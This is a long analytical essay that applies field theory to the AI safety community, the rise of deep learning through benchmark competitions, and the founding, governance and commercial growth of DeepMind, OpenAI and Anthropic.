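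Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth, so their work cannot show whether the AI safety community is unusual. Their article appeared in a journal issue highly critical of the industry. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a Tech Policy Press podcast about the issue, quotes the issue's claim that a few industrialists' power, wealth and ideology limit what computer scientists can publish. In the notes for another podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, the hosts say Ahmed argues that the community sustains itself by reproducing a sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American hostility to China. Critics of this kind tend to see AI safety as close to the incumbents. Transformer, by contrast, describes people worried about existential risk as outsiders who built their own intellectual world, free of academia's baggage but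 perhaps without some of its strengths.

### Challenger, new field or specialism?

Which of these pictures is right depends partly on what AI safety is. It could be an ordinary specialism within machine learning, like speech recognition. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, call it a subfield of AI research. At the time it had no independent conference, and its members met in workshops and panels at NeurIPS and other large events. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that it still has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own. Many of its topics, such as how models cope with unfamiliar data or deliberate attacks, would seem familiar to any machine learning researcher. But unlike most specialists, many people in AI safety believe that their parent field's success could be a catastrophe.

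AI safety could also be a new field beside machine learning, the kind of development that Fligstein and McAdam discuss in Proposition 6. The forums, career advice, grants and prizes support this interpretation. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that it also needs its own rules of evidence. A method that works 99.9 percent of the time is excellent in most AI research, but in alignment the remaining 0.1 percent might contain the disaster that researchers are trying to prevent. Alignment researchers therefore have to show that a system will not do certain things, even when someone is trying to make it do them.

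Navaie's evidence suggests that this separation is incomplete. He coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. One person coding ten papers cannot establish how the whole field behaves, but the result suggests that the stricter rules are still mostly a proposal. Technical safety researchers also still seek recognition from the wider machine learning field, and they compete with its other researchers for posts, computing power and space at the same conferences.

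"Challenger" better describes people who want machine learning to change its priorities, especially those who think developers should sometimes hold back a more capable system. It fits less well for a researcher who studies robustness because the problems are interesting. The forums and funders form a small neighbouring field that supplies the challengers with people and money, which ought to make them less vulnerable to co-optation than groups that rely entirely on stronger partners. This protection is incomplete because researchers who want to look inside the newest models usually need permission from the companies that own them, even when a grant pays their salaries.

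### AI ethics as a second challenger

Like AI safety researchers, researchers in AI ethics and fairness have tried to change what the machine learning field cares about. They study harms such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and automated decisions that people cannot contest. Dean and colleagues trace much of the interest in fairness to a growing awareness of bias in data-driven systems, and to the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of racial inequalities in software used in pretrial detention decisions. A workshop at a machine learning conference grew into an annual conference, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). Only about 630 people attended in 2025, but the conference gives AI ethics an institution that AI safety lacks.

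AI ethics and AI safety researchers have a good deal in common, including the view that a model can score well on the usual tests and still do serious harm. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, they are rivals because they compete for limited attention and funding and disagree about which risks to prioritize. Ethics researchers have mostly studied injustice and harms that are already occurring, while safety researchers try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. Some ethics researchers argue that fears of losing control over AI assume that systems have abilities they often lack, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from present victims. Some people in AI safety have in turn dismissed ethics researchers as deniers of AI's capabilities.

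Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, made the best-known statement of the ethics side's complaint at the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023. As Wang recounts, she asked whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes would not find that existential. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that the choice between ethics and alignment is a false binary, based partly on stereotypes. They have a point, but a false binary can still do damage if funders and journalists act on it. The rivalry also fits Fligstein and McAdam's explanation of why challengers seldom unite, since each group has justified its existence by what makes it different.

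Open hostility is rare in the research literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their safety papers with 1,775 papers from FAccT and another ethics conference, using a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other side and combined the two sets of concerns. They classed 95.4 percent of the papers as "disengagement". Only 32 papers were openly confrontational, about 26 from the ethics side (1.48 percent of its papers) and 6 from the safety side (0.34 percent).

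"Disengagement" is a misleading name for what the researchers measured. They describe it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the two groups, but the category would also include a paper on making image classifiers harder to fool, which has no particular reason to discuss discrimination. The result shows how seldom the two literatures discuss each other's concerns, but it is little evidence of hostility. The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers checked a subset by hand, their agreement with the model was modest at first and improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgments.

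When the groups do engage with each other, they usually discuss whose values an AI system should follow. Moral reasoning is a topic in about 30 percent of the 59 papers that seriously try to combine the two sets of concerns, compared with about 10 percent of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 covers resistance to attack, a standard topic in technical safety research.

Since 2025 there have been some signs of an alliance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, one of whom also has a post at Google DeepMind, point to the new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, though it had only about three full-time staff in the 2025 headcount. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further and argue that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. They also want researchers who study social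 harms to be included in political discussions of safety.

Their definition would create a larger coalition, at least on paper, and Fligstein and McAdam associate virtually united challengers with transformation. But it might also make it easier for incumbents to absorb the challengers. If work on any kind of harm counts equally as safety, a company can truthfully say that it invests in safety while working on the problems that cost it least. A coalition would need to agree on which harms a company must address before it releases a model, which the two groups have not yet done.

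## How did neural networks go from the margin of the field to its centre?

Neural networks are programs in which many simple units, loosely inspired by brain cells, pass numbers to one another and learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. The leading figures in artificial intelligence dismissed them around 1970, and many machine learning researchers did so again around 2000, but they have dominated the field since 2013. Their supporters' rise is the best-documented case of challengers becoming dominant in machine learning. Historians of this episode do not use Fligstein and McAdam's terms, so fitting it to their theory takes some interpretation.

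### The perceptron

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed the perceptron, a neural network that learned to recognise simple images. The hardware version had 400 photoelectric cells, and electric motors adjusted its connections as it learned. The US Navy paid for much of the work. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported a prediction that within about a year the machine would recognise its surroundings without human training.

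Most of the money for AI went to the rival of neural networks, symbolic AI, which programmed computers to reason by applying explicit rules to symbols, much as a person does in a logical proof. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) tells the history of AI as a long conflict between the two approaches. It cites an estimate that a small circle of symbolic AI researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 percent of the AI funding that the Air Force and ARPA (the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA) gave out between 1964 and 1974.

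In 1969 two members of that circle, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, published *Perceptrons*, a book about what such machines could not compute. Their best-known example concerns a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should fire only when exactly one is 1. It must not fire when both are 0, so the threshold cannot be below zero. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so each weight must exceed the threshold. The sum of the two weights then also exceeds the threshold, so any weights that meet these conditions make the machine wrongly fire when both inputs are 1.

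The proof is correct but applies only to the single-layer machine. An extra layer could contain one unit that fires when at least one input is 1 and another that fires when both are, and the output could subtract the second from the first. Even so, funding for neural networks dried up after the book, and Rosenblatt died in a boating accident two years later.

Historians and participants disagree about how much Minsky and Papert's book mattered. In Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson says that neural networks fell out of favour mainly because nobody could work out how to train networks with several layers. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran emphasises power more. In his view, the official story that Minsky and Papert had shown the field must abandon the approach was a result of the rise of symbolic AI, which had its own system for allocating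 money and authority. Specialists at the time could interpret the same findings quite differently. His thesis, *Historical sociology of neural network research*, adds that once a controversy has closed, the losers find it harder and harder to make their arguments sound plausible.

Both explanations have some merit. Nobody had a working training method in the 1960s, but according to Cardon and colleagues, versions of the method that later succeeded appeared in 1970 and 1974, and it became well known only in 1986. A larger and better-funded community might have adopted it sooner, though the computers of the 1970s would have limited its use.

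### DARPA changes the rules

Symbolic AI had its own crisis in the late 1980s. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules specialists had to supply one by one. The systems were slow to build and made absurd mistakes. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered a rule excluding it. Start-ups closed and grants disappeared.

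Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the later success of neural networks to a change in how DARPA awarded grants. They interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA officials involved. The agency had previously given large grants to a few prominent researchers and asked little about results. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they relied on how confident a speaker looked and how the other grant holders reacted. In 1985 one manager, Allen Sears, proposed competitions instead. Every team would attempt the same task, such as transcribing speech, on data it had not seen. The most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

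His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. A Carnegie Mellon team entered a rule-based program, and the company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that estimates which words most probably produced a sequence of sounds. Linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams taking part, it beat the rule-based approach decisively, which settled an argument that had gone on for years.

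Benchmarking spread from speech to language processing and computer vision. Organisers kept the scoring data separate from the training data so that a program could not succeed by memorising the answers, and leaderboards tracked the best results over time. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that DARPA had the authority and the money to make this the norm. One speech researcher complained that it was like being in first grade again, but people took part because money was scarce. This looks like a settlement in which a powerful outsider, DARPA, restores order on its own terms. Neural network researchers could not have imposed this norm themselves.

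Researchers still judged methods by more than accuracy. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as test results. Many papers included learning curves, which show how many examples a method needs to reach a given accuracy. Theorists valued simple models with mathematical guarantees. Several families of methods were about equally accurate on the small datasets of the time, and different ones were popular at different times.

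### Two decades out of favour

Neural networks had come back in the 1980s under a new name. A group of biologists, physicists and computer scientists began to work on them again after a meeting in California in 1979. In 1986 the group published two volumes called *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a label it chose to avoid the bad reputation of "connectionism", the older word for the approach. Its members also popularised backpropagation, which compares a network's output with the right answer, works backwards to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly. This method could train the extra layers that the 1969 proof had left aside. In 1989 Yann LeCun of AT&T Bell Labs used it to read handwritten zip codes, and banks later used such networks to check the amounts on cheques.

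The revival faded in the 1990s with the arrival of support vector machines, which separate two categories of examples by the widest possible gap. They worked very well on small datasets, and their mathematics also made training more reliable. Training a model reduces its error step by step, like walking downhill. A support vector machine's error surface is convex, or bowl-shaped, so every downhill path leads to the lowest point. A neural network's surface has many valleys, and training may finish in a poor one. Reviewers repeatedly cited this as a reason to reject papers on neural networks.

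According to Cardon and colleagues, institutional support for neural networks became very rare from 1995 to 2007, and the remaining researchers were a small, isolated and cohesive group around LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A computer vision researcher told them that when LeCun was a guest professor at his laboratory, people had to make an effort to eat with him because nobody wanted to go.

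The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded the group through these years. Cardon and colleagues call it the group's exclusive support, which seems too strong, since they also describe how the researchers got practical problems, large datasets and computing power through contact with companies, first AT&T and later Google and others. In 2006, by their account, Hinton coined the term "deep learning", which presented having many layers as a strength and let the group describe support vector machines as "shallow". When the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) rejected its papers in 2007, the group organised its own meeting at a Vancouver hotel and drove participants there. In his contribution, "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", LeCun argued that attachment to tidy theory was holding back better methods. By then the group had money, a meeting place and a name, the kind of organisation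 that Fligstein and McAdam think people need before they can turn a grievance into a challenge.

The story of neural networks' exile comes mainly from people who took part in their revival. Cardon and colleagues rely on three anonymous interviews with French researchers, although one admits to having shared the general disdain. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), also remembers "a lot of stigma". But when Cardon and colleagues compared two large sets of Web of Science papers, they found that neural networks had clearly overtaken symbolic AI in academic influence by the mid-1990s, just as the supposed exile began.

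These findings are compatible because the database covers all the sciences. An engineer could use a neural network as a tool while machine learning conferences rejected papers on how to improve one. LeCun and his colleagues were marginal in the field whose recognition they wanted, but they had fewer problems outside it.

### Why an outsider could win on accuracy

Ranking methods by accuracy helps outsiders because they only need a program that makes fewer mistakes on the test data. They do not have to persuade anyone that a method is elegant, or master the theory that established researchers consider essential. Reviewers criticised neural networks for weaknesses such as the lack of guarantees and the difficulty of explaining what a trained network has learned, but these do not lower a score on a leaderboard.

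The test also has to favour the outsider's strengths. Neural networks have many adjustable connections and need many examples to set them well, so they were at a disadvantage on small datasets. LeCun's zip code collection in the 1980s had 9,298 examples. In 2009 a team under the computer scientist Li Fei-Fei introduced ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs that thousands of online workers had labelled by hand. The annual contest based on it ran from 2010 to 2017, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), and used about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories.

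More data requires more computing. Training a network consists largely of simple multiplications, many of which can be done at the same time. Graphics processors, designed for video games and film effects, do this very well. Andrew Ng and his students showed that these chips could train a neural network as much as 70 times faster. According to Koch and Peterson, other methods could not exploit either graphics processors or large datasets to the same extent. Once both became available, the ranking of methods was likely to change even if nobody invented a better network.

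In 2012, Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky entered the ImageNet contest with a network now known as AlexNet. Its design was nearly identical to that of LeCun's 1989 network, but because it ran on graphics cards it could have about 60 million adjustable values instead of 10,000. The vision researcher who told Cardon and colleagues about LeCun's visit recalled that the best three rivals had error rates of 27.03, 27.18 and 27.68 percent, while AlexNet had about 17 percent. The researcher was speaking more than five years later and credited the network with 100 million values, so the details may be unreliable. But Koch and Peterson also describe a lead of over 10 percent, so the size of the win is not in much doubt.

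The same researcher described the announcement, made at a computer vision conference that October. Leading figures in the room objected that the method would fail on harder kinds of object recognition. Someone asked whether the model would still work if the image moved, and the young presenter did not understand the question, so LeCun answered from the back of the room. Li then asked LeCun whether these models were so different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. He replied, with evident pleasure, that they were exactly the same and had won all the competitions.

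The vision researchers whose methods lost to AlexNet had spent about ten years designing ways to extract edges, corners and other features from images, and they expected to be able to explain why each step was there. They saw this as the core of their work, but AlexNet learned its own features from the examples. Wilson thinks that without ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, because it took striking results on a familiar test to change people's minds. Parallel improvements on other image and language tasks suggest that the change would have come eventually, though probably less dramatically.

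### How far the field changed

Koch and Peterson also measured the change by searching 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords belonging to five approaches to AI. They estimated the rate at which new papers on each approach appeared. The rate for neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while the others stayed roughly flat. Because the field was growing fast, the other approaches' share of it shrank, although Koch and Peterson exaggerate a little when they say that these approaches "effectively faded away". Their sample leaves out the International Conference on Learning Representations, which LeCun, Bengio and others founded for deep learning in 2013, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025). Neural network research therefore probably grew more than they measured.

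The interviews help explain why the change lasted. When researchers need a record score to publish in a good venue, the safest plan is to improve the winning method slightly. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was the path of least resistance, since it guaranteed some improvement, whereas nobody could plan an intellectual breakthrough. Companies had the data and the computers, and they wanted the results for their products. Google hired Hinton and Ng to run its new AI laboratory, and Facebook hired LeCun to start one in 2013.

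A later version of the study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarks and deep learning as symbiotic. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and because the networks were opaque, researchers found it harder to judge them in any other way.

### Transformation, or victory under the old rules?

This can reasonably be called a transformation. People whose papers the conferences had rejected were soon running the best-funded laboratories in the field, and designing networks replaced designing features by hand as the prestigious work. In 2007 LeCun's side had held a protest meeting in a hotel. At NeurIPS ten years later it was the side being criticised, when Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht used an award speech to compare deep learning to alchemy and recalled how the conference's "rigor police" had once kept them honest. LeCun replied angrily that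 avoiding a method because theory had not caught up with it was like looking for lost keys under a street light.

LeCun's defence rested on results, which DARPA had made the main standard thirty years before. AlexNet won a contest that vision researchers already accepted as a fair test. NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning remained leading venues, and many founders of the new conference had long been central contributors to them, as *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* notes. The challengers' original vision did not prevail either. *Parallel Distributed Processing* aimed to overturn the prevailing theory of the mind, but most people who now use neural networks have little interest in that argument.

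The field seems to have changed twice, about 25 years apart. DARPA first changed the main rule, and neural network researchers then overturned the ranking because they were better than anyone else at meeting it. Their success also made the rule stricter, since theory, simplicity and using little data no longer competed with accuracy on nearly equal terms. Their victory counts as a transformation if that requires only a new distribution of power and the success of a once-despised approach, but it falls short if the challengers' own aims must become the test for everyone, because the test existed before they won.

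The three conditions that Fligstein and McAdam associate with transformation fit unevenly:

- *An unusually strong shock.* The chips and the images came from outside the field, but they did not take away the incumbents' money or allies. They damaged the incumbents' claim to know which methods worked best.
- *Defection by incumbents or their allies.* This clearly happened. Vision researchers took up the method within a few years, and large companies put their money behind it. Most of the defections came after the contest, however, so they help to explain why the victory lasted better than why it occurred.
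- *United opposition.* This was missing. The group was cohesive but tiny, and it did not form an alliance with symbolic researchers or with anyone else who had lost ground. A group that can win a contest outright has less need of a coalition.

Fligstein and McAdam's account of invasion by outsiders fits better. Krizhevsky and Hinton came to computer vision from elsewhere and did not feel bound by its conventions, and LeCun, a longtime challenger in the field, took their side. Fligstein and McAdam also say that a successful new vision of a field should relieve its members of burdens that the old one imposed. Deep learning did this by freeing researchers from designing features by hand. The theory explains less about the role of the scoring system. Without a test that both sides accepted, the vision researchers could have argued for years that the method would not work.

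### What AI safety has and lacks

Neural network researchers had a shared metric, a product that companies wanted and a way to show they were right with fairly few resources. AI safety researchers have some of each, but not enough of any to expect the same kind of victory.

Safety researchers have many tests but no single score that the field accepts as the measure of a safe system. This is partly because no one can label in advance everything a future system might do wrong, the way people can label whether a photograph shows a rhinoceros.

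Companies have a commercial reason to support alignment research that makes models more reliable, because customers prefer systems that do what they intend. They have no such reason to support research concluding that they should delay a model. Neural network researchers never faced this division, because their method gave Google and Facebook more of what those companies already wanted. They could join the incumbents without giving up much, whereas someone who joins a company to slow it down probably has to give up more.

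Demonstrations can support only some of safety researchers' claims. Krizhevsky needed graphics cards and a public dataset, and any sceptic with similar equipment could check the result. Safety researchers can also show, with few resources, that an existing model gives dangerous advice or learns to please its raters. But their most distinctive claims are about systems that nobody has built yet, and the most convincing proof that an advanced system could cause a catastrophe would come only if one happened.

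In other ways AI safety is better placed than neural networks were around 2000, when neural network research relied on one Canadian institute for funding and some researchers struggled to get papers accepted. AI safety has several wealthy donors, its members already work inside the leading companies, and governments consult them.

The history also suggests that someone other than safety researchers could supply the missing metric. Neural networks benefited from a rule that DARPA had imposed for its own reasons, and a government or a large customer could in principle do the same for safety by refusing to buy systems that fail a test. This would be harder than DARPA's task, because everybody could agree what a correct transcript was, while officials still disagree about whether safety means preventing discrimination, mass casualties or both.

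A single score would also have drawbacks. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* accepts that benchmarks give big technology companies a structural advantage, while granting that they have driven progress. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should judge papers by their ideas, cites evidence that a method's apparent superiority often depends on which test set the researchers happened to use. In image recognition, that kind of error leads to a misleading ranking, but in safety it could lead a company to release a dangerous model that scored well.

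## Why did people worried about AI risk found leading AI labs?

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic thought that advanced AI could be disastrous, but they set out to build it because they expected others to do so anyway and thought they would be more careful than those others. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, which had bought DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI.

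### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn any intellectual task a person can. Most academic researchers found that goal embarrassing, so the founders were challenging a prevailing opinion more than any particular company. Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 online interview, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

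People who shared this worry helped fund the company. Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel, who became a major investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by an early AI safety organisation. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype developer who later gave heavily to AI safety, also invested. So did Elon Musk, who said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million or more. As a condition of the sale, the founders asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of their work. Google agreed but never published a list of members, and press accounts describe a single meeting, in 2015 at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The board had no independent power, since Google owned the company and decided whether the board would meet. The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure closer to a charity's, because they thought no single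 company should control very powerful AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab and put Hassabis in charge of both.

### OpenAI's founding

In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, in an email later made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he told Musk he thought that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In June he proposed a laboratory that would treat safety as a "first-class requirement".

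They launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December, with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. Musk thought announcing $100 million would sound hopeless beside Google's spending, so OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges. Far less money arrived. Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Keeping staff was also expensive. Around the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make the whole team large counter-offers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

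A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors could in principle put humanity's interests ahead of revenue. By 2017, however, the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars a year to compete with Google, and they began discussing a for-profit company. Musk wanted to control it. Sutskever and Brockman replied in an email that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and that creating a structure that could let Musk become the dictator would be a bad idea. Musk left in 2018 after failing to win the others over, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

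In 2019 OpenAI created a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control of the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They had the legal authority to dismiss him but gave the public and the staff almost no explanation.

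Microsoft, by then committed to investing about $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had money at stake because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Sutskever changed his mind and signed the letter. Within five days Altman was back as chief executive, and only D'Angelo remained of the four directors who had dismissed him.

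The evidence is mixed on whether this was a fight between safety and profit, as commentators often describe it. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board concluded in 2024 that the old board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Both accounts could be true, since a board that can't trust its chief executive can't supervise safety either. In Fligstein's terms, the directors had formal authority but little social skill, while Altman had plenty.

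### The 2025 restructuring and *Musk v. OpenAI*

The cap on returns made it harder to raise money. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would have lost control of the company. After months of criticism, and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In October it removed the cap and turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

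The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company's shares and the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft received about 27 percent of the shares. The attorneys general also obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding questions of safety and security. The safeguard therefore remained legally in place, though almost the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company when the change took effect.

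Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of "stealing a charity". The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. After three weeks, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. The law gave him three years to sue, and jurors found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day. The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she suggested an appeal would be difficult because the lateness of the claim was a question of fact.

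The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit because he filed it too late, so it did not consider whether the other founders had misused his donations and broken promises to him to enrich themselves, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The verdict therefore leaves open whether a court would hold an AI lab to the public purpose for which it first raised money.

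In the rest of the lawsuit, Musk and his AI company, xAI, argue that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition through exclusive deals over technology and computing power, and by limiting investment in OpenAI's rivals. The judge doubted these claims because competition in AI is fierce, but she asked for fuller arguments instead of dismissing them, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* ("AI's lawsuit of the century is not over"). She also appointed a mediator in July. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition. Because Musk wants to defeat OpenAI in the market as well as in court, his lawsuit is a poor test of whether anyone can enforce a founding promise.

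### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020. Fourteen other researchers, including his sister Daniela, eventually followed him to Anthropic, according to a company profile by Contrary Research. Amodei said the group believed that models would keep improving almost indefinitely as developers used more computing power, but that computing power alone would not give a model good values, so developers also had to work on alignment. He added that the members trusted one another, which suggests that they trusted OpenAI's leaders less.

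The AI safety community again supplied early money. Tallinn led the first investment round, of $124 million, in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX led a $580 million round the next year.

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start, and in 2023 it created a Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep the company to its purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company and backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust holds a special class of stock that gives it no profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, though it can't dismiss the chief executive directly.

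The limits of the trust's power became clearer when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator, gives the seven founders a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Its present chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is a leader in global health, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and Anthropic has also appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

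This structure protects Anthropic's leaders from impatient shareholders much better than it protects the public from Anthropic's leaders. In 2023, OpenAI's staff defeated its directors by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders and staff would have a formal way to do the same. That could be useful if the trustees became reckless, but it also means the trust can restrain the founders only as long as the staff would not side with the founders against it.

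### From challengers to incumbents

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). In November 2026 the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record, and its valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading. Its sales were running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reported.

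OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Anthropic led the other American labs in Stanford HAI's March 2026 comparison but has since lost that lead. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had a difficult third quarter, when several of its models were unpopular and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI and Anthropic are now clearly incumbents in the market, and so is Google, whose main AI laboratory is DeepMind.

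But their position depends on other companies. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $600 billion over a decade with about eight suppliers of computing power, including at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. Amazon and Google are also among its largest shareholders, and Google has committed to invest up to $40 billion in it. OpenAI's founders wanted to create an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted something better still, but Anthropic now relies on Google for money and computing power.

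Anthropic has also begun to lose some of its original supporters. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped to create it. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced that it had signed a protest called the MisAnthropic Statement, along with scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders.

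Critics also disagreed about the prospectus, the part of the filing addressed to investors. In *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist found it remarkable that a company selling shares would warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to society". Mowshowitz, who worries much more about extinction, thought Anthropic mentioned it too briefly and tried to sound like a normal company. Anthropic has to reassure both investors and a movement that fears its product, and it can rarely do so with the same statement.

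### The case for building at the frontier

The argument for founding such a lab is that advanced AI is coming whether or not careful people build it, that a careful lab among the leaders can influence how the others behave, and that safety researchers need the most capable models to study. In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic says this need for safety research on frontier systems is a major reason the company exists.

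Good evidence suggests that somebody would have built advanced AI anyway. Google had the money and the researchers, and in 2017 its staff published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But the people who feared the technology may have made it arrive sooner, leaving less time for safety research. Google's purchase of DeepMind helped provoke the founding of OpenAI, disagreements at OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can use the argument that AI is coming anyway to justify founding another company, which then competes for staff and investors and gives the others a reason to hurry.

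Nobody can say how much time was lost this way. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Defenders of Anthropic can reasonably say that its restraint achieved little because a competitor was ready to go ahead, but that competitor was also founded by people worried about AI risk. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had tried to prevent such a race by promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI first, but no leading lab has yet stopped competing to help another.

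Amodei calls his hope of influencing rivals a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, which requires stronger precautions for more capable models. This may be a sign of influence, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar pressure from regulators could have led the labs to similar policies. The newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites better evidence of Anthropic's influence, a judgement by the research organisation GovAI that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

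Rivals also influence Anthropic. When it weakened its own commitments in 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it no longer made sense to make them alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". A lab is not leading on how careful to be, the question that matters most, if its rivals determine how careful it can be. Dubach adds that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor for their revenue and contracts.

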